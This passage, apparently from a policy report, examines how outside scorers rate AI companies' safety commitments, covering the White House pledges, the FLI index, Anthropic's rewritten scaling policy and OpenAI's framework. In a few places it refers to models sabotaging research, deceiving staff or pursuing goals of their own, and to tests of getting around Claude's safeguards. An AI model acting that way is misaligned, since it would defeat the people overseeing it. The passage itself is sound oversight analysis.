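The scorers had most trouble with the seventh commitment, in which the companies promised "generally" to empower trust and safety teams, advance safety research, advance privacy and protect children. Wang and colleagues made each of these an indicator. They judged whether a company had empowered its trust and safety team (usually the staff who deal with abuse and harmful content) by checking whether it named such a team and whether its documents showed that the team had the resources and authority to deal with risks such as bias and misinformation. Neither test appears in the White House text. The second is also worded inconsistently, since the paper's list of criteria requires both resources and authority, while the body of the paper requires only one of them.

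Only Google and Inflection passed. Google's trust and safety team reviewed products before launch, and Inflection's safety team had the power to block malicious users. OpenAI had set up a Safety and Security Committee but failed because the scorers found no mention of a trust and safety team. Microsoft and Cohere also failed, although both had councils for responsible AI. A company could therefore have a powerful safety team under another name and score zero, and another pair of careful scorers might well have passed several of the companies that failed.

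The test for protecting children was much easier to pass. Working with an organisation such as Thorn, which fights child sexual abuse, was usually enough, and 11 of the 16 companies earned the point. Meta was one of them, although the authors point out that end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They credited a helpful step even if the company was doing something contrary elsewhere.

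No company passed the indicator on helping citizens understand AI. To pass, a scheme had to be more than a one-off and cover the technology's nature, capabilities, limitations and impact. Microsoft and OpenAI had set up a $2 million fund for AI education, but OpenAI got no point for it because the fund's description mentioned only capabilities. The difference between 11 passes and none is probably due as much to the tests as to the companies.

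Splitting a commitment into indicators can also change what companies must do to fulfill it. In the commitment on outside reports of flaws, the companies promised to set up bounties, contests or prizes, *or* to include AI systems in their existing bounty programs. Wang and colleagues made each alternative a separate indicator. Google extended its existing program to generative AI, which the commitment allowed, but got only one point out of two. The average score for this commitment was 34.4%. If either alternative had been enough, half of the companies would have fulfilled the commitment in full and the average would have been 50%.

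### What the companies scored

On average, the companies met 53.3% of the indicators, or 16 of 30. (In the conference proceedings version, Wang and colleagues give 54% in the abstract but 53.3% in the results.) OpenAI came first with 25 indicators, or 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Apple came last with four indicators, or 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

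| Commitment | Number of indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated sound and images | 4 | 92% |
| Publish reports on new models | 7 | 64% |
| Prioritize research on societal risks | 4 | 55% |
| Share information about risks | 4 | 53% |
| Red-team models | 3 | 35% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% |

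The companies' overall scores count every indicator equally, so the promise to publish reports counts more than three times as much as the promise to reward outsiders. Weighting the eight commitments equally instead changes the results slightly, lowering the mean to 49% and putting Microsoft ahead of Google.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, had the six highest scores. They averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies. Membership was enough to satisfy two of the indicators on sharing information, but those two account for at most seven percentage points of the 34-point gap.

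Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed that September averaged 44.6%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices suited the promises better. If so, the gap has more to do with which companies the White House approached first than with how hard each tried afterwards. The scores also cannot show what signing achieved, because nobody scored the companies before they signed. A company that was already running a bounty program for its models in June 2023 would get the same point as one that started a program because of the promise.

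### Points for promises that did not apply

Half of the companies included in the 92% average for marking AI-generated content got full marks by default. Wang and colleagues gave all four points to Anthropic, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce and Scale AI because their flagship models did not produce sound or images, so the promise did not apply. They also calculated an average of 83.9% for the other eight companies, which is still higher than for any other commitment.

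Palantir got another three points by default for protecting model weights, because the authors did not consider it a frontier developer. Half of its 14 points therefore came from promises that did not apply to it. Without the inapplicable indicators, Palantir met seven out of 23, or 30%, and falls from tenth place to 14th. Adobe, which earned all of its 11 points, climbs from joint 13th to joint tenth, while the rankings of the top companies hardly change.

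Palantir's default points also explain why the paper's average score for protecting weights is 17% in the abstract but 22.9% in the results. Sixteen companies scored on three indicators could earn 48 points in total. In the company-by-company tables, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI have two points each, Amazon and Google have one each, and Palantir has three. That makes 11 out of 48, or 22.9%, so the figure in the results fits the tables. Without Palantir's three points, the total would be 8 out of 48, or about 17%. The overall mean of 53.3% also includes those three points.

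Without those points, the total is eight out of 48, or 17%. This fits the reported count of 11 companies that scored zero on weights, which includes Palantir. Neither total, with or without those points, is quite satisfactory, because a company with no frontier model to protect has neither kept nor broken the promise. Leaving Palantir out gives eight out of 45, or 18%.

### How often the two scorers agreed

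The two scorers gave the same answer to 363 of the 480 questions, or 75.6%. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement. But two people who answered by tossing coins would agree on about half of all yes-or-no questions, so the raw percentage makes inter-rater agreement look better than it was. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, corrects for this. It takes the agreement beyond what chance would produce and divides it by the most that was possible:

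kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The paper reports neither kappa nor how often each scorer said yes, so an outsider can only estimate kappa. If each scorer said yes to about 53% of the questions, the same share as in the final scores, both would say yes by chance 0.53 × 0.53 = 28% of the time, and both would say no 0.47 × 0.47 = 22% of the time. Chance agreement would then be about 50%, and kappa would be (0.756 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or about 0.51. That is about halfway between chance and perfect agreement, and it counts as "moderate" on a widely used scale, one step below "substantial".

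Agreement on the difficult questions was probably lower. All 16 companies got a point for belonging to the US AI Safety Institute's consortium, and the default points described above make another 35 that needed little judgment. If the scorers agreed on all 51 of these, they agreed on 312 of the other 429 questions, and the same calculation gives a kappa of about 0.45. This is also an estimate, because the paper does not identify which questions caused the disagreements. It attributes many of the disagreements to the vague wording of the commitments.

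The scorers disagreed on 117 questions, or about seven per company. The group's discussions will have corrected some mistakes, but another group might have settled the same cases differently. OpenAI scored one indicator higher than Anthropic, and six companies scored between 11 and 14, so the order within either group deserves little weight. The gap between OpenAI's 25 indicators and Apple's four is too large for such disagreements to explain.

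### What a zero means

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company could have fulfilled seven of the eight commitments without disclosing it publicly. A zero in their tables therefore means that they did not find sufficient public evidence, and the company may still have done what it promised.

A company can score zero for a practice it follows if it doesn't disclose enough detail. Salesforce reported that it had run 19 internal red-teaming exercises, and Apple described attacks on its models by staff and outsiders. Both got zero for internal red-teaming because neither said which risks the exercises covered. Google probably has a program to detect insider threats, but it got zero on that measure because the scorers found no document connecting such a program to its Gemini models.

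The low average score for protecting weights is especially hard to interpret. It could reflect poor security or a sensible reluctance to describe security arrangements to potential thieves. Wang and colleagues accept that complete openness could weaken security, but they argue that because at least one company met each of the three indicators, the others could probably disclose more without harm. That is a fair criticism of the companies' transparency, but it doesn't show how well they protect the weights.

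A point has a similar limitation. OpenAI got one for describing a system that controls access to its model weights, but nobody outside the company had to test the system. The scorers did check companies' claims against the wording of the commitments. Eight of the companies had publicly discussed how they were keeping their commitments, and some had judged themselves generously. Meta, for example, counted the material it published about its models as sharing information with other companies and governments, but Wang and colleagues gave credit only for sharing information that wasn't already public.

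They were more impressed by Anthropic, which has a web page listing each of its commitments next to what it has done about it. They recommend that all future signatories publish something similar, perhaps six months after signing, and say what they changed because of their commitments. This would make scoring much easier and supply the missing baseline, although the scorers would still be relying on the companies' word.

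### Grades from a panel of experts

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is more recent and broader in scope. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, rates how good companies' safety practices are, rather than whether they have kept one set of promises. The Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators, with evidence up to 3 June 2026. The indicators fall into six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing.

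The institute's staff collected evidence from company documents, safety benchmarks (standard tests that anyone can run on a model), news reports and a survey of the companies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the survey. A panel of seven outside experts then assigned the grades. It included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance program at Oxford.

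The panel's reviewers read the evidence for a domain and gave each company one letter grade for it, rather than scoring the 37 indicators separately. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator, and not every reviewer graded every domain. The institute converted the letters into numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to zero for an F, averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain and then averaged the six domains. The table shows the overall result and three of the domains.

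| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Information sharing | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B− | B+ | B− |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | B− | C |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | B− | C |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C− | D+ | D− |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | D− | D | C− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | D− | D | C− |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D− | D− |
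| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | D− | F |

OpenAI's score of 2.28 appears as a C in the institute's table and as a C+ in its text. The table is right, because a C+ starts at 2.3. The industry scored lowest on existential safety, which concerns plans for controlling systems that could match or exceed human abilities. Anthropic and OpenAI had the highest grade in that domain, a D+, and six of the nine companies failed.

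Reviewers with this much discretion can consider things that a yes-or-no indicator misses. A company with a good whistleblowing policy and a record of punishing whistleblowers would get full marks if only the policy were scored. The panel could mark it down for its record, as it did with Meta. But outsiders can't work out how the reviewers reached a grade. The institute keeps individual grades confidential and doesn't report how often reviewers agreed, so outsiders can't estimate a kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance.

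The written scales leave plenty of room for disagreement. In the governance domain, a company gets a B for defined roles with "minor gaps in enforcement or transparency", and a C for basic mechanisms with "limited clarity or inconsistent application". Two experts could easily give the same company different grades. The experts disagreed about how to treat missing evidence. Some found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others observed that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there.

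Small differences in the final scores therefore mean very little. Z.ai is ahead of Alibaba Cloud by 0.01. If one of four reviewers grading a domain raised Alibaba's grade from D to D+, its overall score would rise by slightly more than that. The gap between Anthropic and Mistral means more, since closing it would take large and consistent disagreement across most of the domains.

### Credit for signing and endorsing

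Five of the ten indicators in the information-sharing domain measure voluntary participation. The institute checks whether a company answered the G7's Hiroshima questionnaire, signed the EU's Code of Practice and the Seoul commitments, and answered the institute's own survey. It also checks whether the company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and controllable.

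Indicators that credit companies for signing a pledge are reliable because anyone can check a signature, but their validity is more doubtful. If the aim is to learn whether companies keep their promises, giving them credit for making one is circular. Mistral signed the commitments at Seoul, but the institute found that it still had no safety framework. Its signature could earn it credit for information sharing even while the missing framework counted against it in another domain.

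The institute reports that companies without a framework could gain some credit even in the frameworks domain for having signed relevant safety commitments, though one reviewer dismissed these commitments as "generic and used only as a reference".

Some signatures are more informative than others. Signing the EU's Code gives a company specific duties towards a regulator, so it is some guide to how the company will have to behave. Endorsing the superintelligence statement creates no duties. It also expresses a political opinion, and a careful company might reasonably oppose a ban while a careless one supported it.

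The survey indicator rewards companies for cooperating with the scorers. This is partly justified because the survey asks about matters that companies rarely publish, such as whistleblowing policies and in-house use of models. But it makes grades harder to compare over time. xAI fell from a D in the previous edition to an F in this one, which was also the first edition for which it did not submit the survey. Reviewers had more serious complaints about xAI, including gaps in its tests and the sexual images that its chatbot Grok produced. Because reviewers chose their own weights, nobody can tell how much the missing survey affected xAI's grade.

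The institute also added two indicators in this edition, on serious incidents and military use, and the panel gained a member. A company's grade can therefore change because the company, the indicators or the panel changed.

The Future of Life Institute says that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful, which it calls a significant limitation given the stakes. It also finds it hard to tell a company with poor practices from one that simply discloses little. It warns that safety culture is difficult to observe and that reviewers' backgrounds influence their judgments.

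Companies disclose so little about how they protect model weights that the institute does not try to assess it. Wang and colleagues scored it despite the same lack of evidence, and gave most companies zero. The institute's choice avoids treating non-disclosure as failure, but it also means that a company can disclose nothing about this protection without lowering its score in the index.

### Ratings of transparency and of frameworks

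The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Stanford researchers first published in October 2023, avoids part of this problem by measuring only how much developers disclose. Its 100 indicators cover the data and computing power used to build a model, the model's capabilities and risks, and its use in society. Wang and colleagues, two of whom (Rishi Bommasani and Kevin Klyman) also worked on the index, modelled their method on it.

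A transparency index measures disclosure, so a zero for lack of public evidence is correct. A developer that tests its models thoroughly and keeps the results secret deserves its low score, but it would be a mistake to read that score as a measure of safety.

Ratings of safety frameworks are also narrower than the institute's overall grades. SaferAI, a risk-management non-profit, publishes a ranking of companies' frameworks, which it updated in July 2026. It assesses how a company identifies risks, whether it turns them into measurable thresholds, what safeguards follow and who has the authority to enforce them. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and much of its evidence for its own frameworks domain, but the panel assigned the grades. The grades in the table above therefore give a current rating of frameworks on SaferAI's indicators, but they are not SaferAI's own scores.

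Anthropic got the highest grade, a B−, because reviewers found its definitions, thresholds and descriptions of possible threats the most detailed. OpenAI's framework lets company leadership override the Safety Advisory Group, and Google DeepMind's leaves unclear who makes the decisions. Reviewers also criticized companies for rarely stating thresholds as numbers, and the leading companies for weakening their pledges to pause development.

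The panel gave xAI only a D, although it has published a framework. Reviewers found some useful threat analysis in the framework, but no person or body with defined authority to act when a model crosses a threshold. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which have no framework, each got a D−, one step lower. Their dedicated safety teams helped their grades.

### What it means when the rankings agree

Only four companies appear in both the White House scores and the institute's index. Wang and colleagues ranked OpenAI first, followed by Anthropic, Google and Meta. Eighteen months later, the institute's panel ranked Anthropic first and OpenAI second, with Google DeepMind and Meta again third and fourth. The panel's grades for frameworks put the four companies in the same order as its overall grades.

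This match is less impressive than it sounds, because two unrelated rankings of four companies would agree at least this closely one time in six. Of the 24 possible orders, four are either identical to a given order or differ from it only by swapping two neighbours.

The two sets of scores are compatible, even though their levels look very different (OpenAI has 83% on one measure and a C on the other). Wang and colleagues looked for minimal evidence that a company had done what it promised, while the panel judged whether it was doing enough. A company can keep a set of modest promises and still fall well short of what safety experts would like.

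Agreement between rankings is some evidence that the order doesn't depend on one scorer's habits or on one way of dividing up the questions. It is much weaker evidence that the order is correct, because the scorers read many of the same kinds of documents. If a company claimed in a system card to have run a test that it never ran, every scorer who relied on system cards would give it credit. These scorers would also tend to favour companies that publish a lot, which are often those with the most staff to do the writing.

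The institute's frameworks domain and SaferAI's ranking share indicators as well as documents, so it would be no surprise if their results matched. Wang and colleagues found that their own results largely agreed with an article in *MIT Technology Review*, whose reporter asked the first seven signatories of the White House commitments what they had done and received answers from six. But the article also relied heavily on the companies' own accounts.

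A better test would compare rankings based on different kinds of evidence. The institute's domain on current harms comes closest, because it relies more on benchmarks and reported incidents than on what companies write about themselves. The institute describes benchmark results as a floor, and one reviewer objected that the domain did not fully represent the harm AI is already causing. Still, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind take the top three places in this domain too, so their lead does not come only from writing better documents.

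Meta ranks fourth overall, but its D− on current harms is below the C− that Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received. Reviewers cited Meta's record on children's safety. A comparison based only on published safety frameworks would have placed Meta above the two Chinese companies, because neither of them has published one.

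## What happens to the measure when a company changes its commitments?

A score compares a company's conduct with its promises, which the company can rewrite. Suppose a company makes ten promises and keeps seven, for a score of 70%. If it then withdraws the three it broke, its score rises to 100% even though its conduct hasn't changed.

A scorer can avoid this problem by holding the company to its original ten promises, or by ignoring its promises and using a standard that outsiders wrote. In the table below, the outsiders list 20 good practices, and the company follows nine. The last column shows a different policy, in which the company withdraws no promises and adds five harder ones. It keeps two of the five, and both are practices on the outsiders' list that it had not followed before.

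| Scored against | At the start | After withdrawing the three broken promises | After adding five harder promises and keeping two |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's current text | 7 of 10 (70%) | 7 of 7 (100%) | 9 of 15 (60%) |
| Its original text | 7 of 10 (70%) | 7 of 10 (70%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| The outsiders' list | 9 of 20 (45%) | 9 of 20 (45%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |

Scoring a company against the current text of its commitments shows whether people can rely on what it says today, and a court applying SB 53 would make the same comparison. But a company then scores best when it weakens its commitments and worst when it attempts more. Scoring against the original text reveals when commitments have been weakened but misses improvements. It also becomes less reliable over time, because a company that replaces an obsolete test with a better one will appear to have broken a promise. Wang and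 colleagues used the original-text method, scoring companies against White House commitments that no company could edit afterwards.

Only the list written by outsiders reflects the better conduct. It does not show whether the company keeps its commitments, and the outsiders may be wrong about what safety requires.

Many safety promises are conditional. A company that withdraws one before the condition arises has neither kept nor broken it. Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause in February 2026, before the condition had arisen.

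### What Anthropic's pledge said before and after

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It was the first safety framework from a frontier developer, and it consisted largely of if-then commitments, which required Anthropic to have certain safeguards in place if a model reached a certain capability level. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026), an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI, compares the old and new policies. Anthropic used to describe the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. This implied that it would pause if the measures weren't ready.

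The first version of the pledge let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, let the company lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, now separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic itself still promises to keep protections against chemical and biological misuse at least as strong as its existing ones. Its recommendations for the industry include a strong argument, at each threshold, that a developer's models will not make catastrophe significantly more likely, and security good enough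 to stop most states from stealing a very capable model. Anthropic says of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

An appendix contains what remains of the pledge to delay. It applies to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic currently defines as those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. The appendix describes three situations:

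- Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will. It will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of this kind. It will delay until it matches their overall reduction of risk.
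- A competitor has adopted a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. It will make a significant effort to match the safeguard, but will not necessarily delay anything.

The new pledge is weaker and harder to verify. An outsider scoring the first of these promises would have to know what Anthropic believed about its competitors' unreleased models. Anthropic admits in the appendix that it will often lack the information to tell whether a situation applies. If it released a highly capable model without delay, outsiders could not tell whether it had broken its promise or had seen a competitor close behind.

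Scoring Anthropic against the old text would not have revealed a broken promise either. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, the company determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, defined as the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. On the policy's update page, Anthropic (2026) wrote that confidently ruling out that threshold was becoming increasingly difficult. The company published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to show in writing how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. Version 3.0 replaced this threshold with the higher one about compressing two years of progress into one. A scorer would find no breach of the old text and no such promise in the new one, and would have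 to compare the two to see the retreat.

### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' answer

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons in its announcement of the new version. First, the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high. Slower laboratory studies also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time those studies finished. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to meet the highest standards alone. RAND, a research organisation, describes its top level of security for model weights as currently impossible.

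In the policy, Anthropic also argues that if a careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful ones will set the pace, and the careful one will no longer be able to do useful safety research on leading models. It says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defended it in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. But he accepted that readers could easily have got the impression that the company was binding itself "to the mast". A scorer who took the old pledge at face value would have credited Anthropic with a firmer promise than it had made.

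The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), concluded that almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models remained, because Anthropic promises to make a good argument and also decides what counts as one. Williams and Freund worried that the company was now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a pledge to pause would have attracted a lot of scrutiny, and they expected a report that admits high risk to attract less. They also feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

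Anthropic's argument about competition does not address every criticism. Critics suggest that the company could have promised a minimum number of staff or a minimum investment for its safety goals, whatever its competitors did. A long pause might push Anthropic out of the leading group of developers, but a staffing minimum would set it back far less, so the danger of falling behind is a much weaker reason for leaving one out.

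Even so, Williams and Freund came to view the change more favourably. They saw three options for Anthropic. It could keep the pledge and pause, which it believed would do harm. It could keep the pledge and rely on the exception, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little to the risk competitors were already creating. Or it could drop the pledge openly, explain why and publish more, which was the option they preferred.

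### Public goals that do not bind

The additional publications are a Frontier Safety Roadmap and regular Risk Reports. The Roadmap lists goals for security, safeguards against misuse, alignment (making models behave as intended) and public policy, most of them with a target date. Anthropic calls these public goals rather than "hard commitments" and promises to grade its own progress. It also says it will try not to lower a goal just because it can't meet it.

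By late November 2026, Anthropic had closed five of the goals it set in February. Its archive page, *Previous goals* (2026), preserves their original wording and the company's verdicts on them.

| Goal set in February 2026 | Target date | What Anthropic recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Write an internal report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March |
| Choose and begin ambitious security research projects | 1 April 2026 | Finished by 2 April |
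| Publish policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | Fulfilled as of 8 July |
| Check systematically that Claude follows its "constitution", the public document on how it should behave | 1 October 2026 | Retired on 19 October |
| Match outside bounty hunters at finding ways around Claude's safeguards | 1 January 2027 | Finished on 6 October |

Anthropic's completion rate for these five goals depends on the scoring rule. By its own verdicts, Anthropic completed four of the five, or 80%. Excluding the retired goal raises the rate to 100%. Counting only goals with a recorded completion on or before the target date gives two of five, or 40%, because the log does not show whether Anthropic finished the research and policy goals on time or a few days late.

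Anthropic partly met the retired goal. It reported that it had kept the constitution up to date and measured each assessed model against it, but had tested its own methods less extensively than it intended. It also reported that it had stopped routinely checking samples of its training data against the constitution, because the checks found nothing that existing reviews had missed. That may be a sensible reason to stop, but the log doesn't give outsiders enough information to judge.

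Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) logs 12 updates between April and October, and all the verdicts in it are Anthropic's own. The bounty goal has the best evidence. Anthropic reported that its automated system won 23 of 24 comparisons with human submissions and drew the other, but Anthropic designed, ran and judged the test itself. Williams and Freund had warned in March that the company would "effectively be grading its own homework".

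Risk Reports cover more than a system card does. Every three to six months, Anthropic must assess the overall risk from its public models, and from internal models that pose significant additional risks, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. It must also report any Roadmap goals it missed. When a report describes a safeguard, Anthropic promises either to keep its practice consistent with the description or to track and report noteworthy departures. Each report therefore creates a baseline for the next, which could make later reports easier to score, although outsiders would still depend on Anthropic to disclose the departures.

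Outside review of a Risk Report is required only if the report covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions. Anthropic said in February that none of its models yet met the first condition, though it was running pilots. In April it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of its directors, the power to request such a review. The policy also provides for an outside check, roughly once a year, on whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. That check would show whether Anthropic published the reports and the right people approved them, but not whether the models were safe.

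### Did other companies weaken their pledges too?

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own if their models approached danger thresholds. One reviewer said that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. The finding is therefore worth checking against the companies' own words.

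The finding fits Anthropic's documents well, but its timing is less clear for OpenAI. When the institute gathered its evidence, OpenAI's framework was still the version dated 15 April 2025, which METR counted in December 2025 among the eight frameworks with conditions for halting development. That version requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the "Critical" threshold, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. According to the institute, it also lets OpenAI adjust requirements in response to what competitors do. Both assessments can be right, because METR asked whether the framework contained a condition for stopping, while the institute's reviewers asked whether OpenAI could loosen its requirements. But OpenAI's retreat would then date from 2025, not from a change it made in 2026.

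Meta rewrote its framework between the two assessments. In the earlier version, a model reached the critical threshold if it would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophic scenarios Meta had identified. Meta wrote that if it could not reduce that risk, "we will stop development". According to the institute's grading sheets, under the version of 7 April 2026 a model is also critical if continuing to develop it could "substantially contribute" to such a scenario. That is a lower bar, so more models could count as critical.

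The new definition also covers a model whose release would uniquely enable a catastrophe, if Meta can't reduce the risk "in the proposed deployment context". Meta could presumably avoid this part by proposing a more restricted release. The definition therefore became broader in some ways and narrower in others, which does not by itself support the claim that Meta weakened its pledge. Whether it did depends on what Meta promises to do once a model is critical. In its summary, the institute says only that the company "backslided", and does not quote the old and new promises side by side.

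The institute also found that Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive would support a pause. But they wanted several companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop at the same time on terms everyone could verify. No single company can break such a promise, because none has to act until the others agree.

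Grades based on an outside standard can hide this sort of retreat. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), Anthropic had a C+ for its safety framework and 2.67 overall. After it dropped the pledge, its framework grade rose to a B−, and its overall score was 2.66. The institute criticized Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Google DeepMind for weakening pledges in their safety frameworks, but Meta's framework grade also rose, from D+ to C−, while OpenAI's stayed at C+ and Google DeepMind's fell from C+ to C.

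This isn't necessarily inconsistent, because the pledge was only one of the things the panel considered in a framework. But a reader who followed only the grades would not have learned that Anthropic had withdrawn the pledge.

### Does the threat of a penalty make companies promise less?

SB 53's penalties give companies a reason to write vaguer frameworks, but there is less than a year of evidence on whether they have done so.

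Anthropic's documents offer the clearest support for this concern. Anthropic meets its legal duties through a Frontier Compliance Framework, which is separate from the Responsible Scaling Policy that it describes as voluntary. Its more ambitious goals are in the voluntary documents. If it failed to meet one of those goals, it could argue that it had not broken the framework that the Act obliges it to follow. A court might disagree, and a misleading statement about its risk management could still violate the Act.

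According to the institute's grading sheets, the compliance framework says that whether the remaining risk is acceptable "depends on the scale and probability of harm" and on the potential consequences. The framework also includes risk tiers with safety margins, but it would be hard to show that Anthropic had broken the general rule. There is an innocent explanation for having two documents, though, since California and the EU require different contents and Anthropic says it wants to keep its main policy focused on the worst risks. Anthropic did not mention legal penalties among its reasons for dropping the pledge.

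Other evidence suggests that the law was not the cause. More than eight months before the Act took effect, OpenAI adopted the framework that reviewers criticized. Anthropic had already made its policy less prescriptive in 2024. The institute also described the shortage of numerical thresholds as persisting from earlier editions of its index.

The frameworks also expanded as legal deadlines approached. Google DeepMind added manipulation, misalignment and internal use of models, and Meta added loss of control. In June 2026 xAI still had a framework from August 2025 that set thresholds of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage for the malicious uses it wanted to prevent. But reviewers found no procedure connecting these thresholds to xAI's decisions about releasing models, so the thresholds gave outsiders little basis for holding the company accountable.

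The evidence that commitments are generally becoming vaguer is weak so far. Anthropic's case suggests that the Act may instead encourage companies to keep their ambitious promises in a separate document from their enforceable ones. Repeating METR's count would help settle the question, because METR examined the frameworks just before the Act came into force. The new count would have to cover both kinds of document, because otherwise a company that had only moved a promise could appear to have withdrawn it.

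### When a revision is honest, and how an outsider could tell

A company should change its commitments when it learns something about testing. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and reported several breaches of its own rules, including a round of evaluations completed three days after the three-month limit. It then extended the limit to six months, explaining that the shorter interval had led teams to test often rather than well.

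Under the new rule, the late evaluations would have been well within the deadline. This looks like the case in the worked example, where a company improved its score by withdrawing a commitment it had broken. But Anthropic had published the old rule, the breach and the reason, so outsiders could judge the change. A three-day delay is trivial, and the argument for fewer, better tests is plausible, though it would have been less convincing if the company had missed the deadline by three months.

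To follow a change, an outsider needs a change log, a dated archive and a stated reason. The log shows what the company altered, including changes it describes as minor. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic "clarified" a goal on keeping Claude's public constitution up to date. It had aimed to publish a new version within 90 days of relevant internal updates. The 90 days now start only when it deploys a model trained on the new version, which gives it more time. Readers can see this because the archive has both wordings.

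Dates show whether a company changed a promise before or after it fell due. Anthropic had planned to finish the first phase of a project on extremely secure computing by 15 May 2026. On 5 May it moved the date to 30 September, saying it wanted to put the resources into broader security improvements. It retired another goal, on Claude's constitution, 18 days after that goal's target date. A scorer could reasonably count the first goal as postponed and the second as partly missed. Without the dates, both would simply have disappeared from the list of current goals.

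Anthropic's records of changes to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* are least detailed for the largest revision, version 3.0. The policy requires the company to record the differences from the previous version in its change log. The entry for version 2.0 describes 11 changes individually, but the entry for version 3.0 has only two sentences, which call the update a comprehensive rewrite and link to the announcement. The update page has marked-up comparisons for versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for 3.0. Williams and Freund had to work out many of the differences themselves, and found that Anthropic had removed nuclear and radiological risks from the policy without explanation. Anthropic revised the policy again in July, according to the change log in version 3.4 (Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026).

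With good records, a scorer can keep withdrawn promises in the count and label them. The company in the worked example would then have a record of seven promises kept and three withdrawn after a breach, instead of a score of 100%. Anthropic's old pledge would be labelled as withdrawn before it fell due. Outsiders could not tell from that label whether Anthropic was right to withdraw the pledge, but they could later check the reason it gave. Anthropic said it could not bear the burden of a pause alone. If its main competitors adopted strong and verifiable safeguards and it still declined to restore a firmer pledge, that explanation would be much harder to believe.

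## Do the reports match what companies do?

On 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes and runs code. Within days the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks AI companies' safety policies, accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework, which the new law required it to follow. Both sides argued from documents that OpenAI had written and published, so the dispute is a good test of how much outsiders can learn from them.

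### What OpenAI's framework required

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) rates a model "High" for cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. For a High model, the framework requires protection against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment". This protection is meant to stop the model from acting against its developer, for instance by deceiving staff or sabotaging research.

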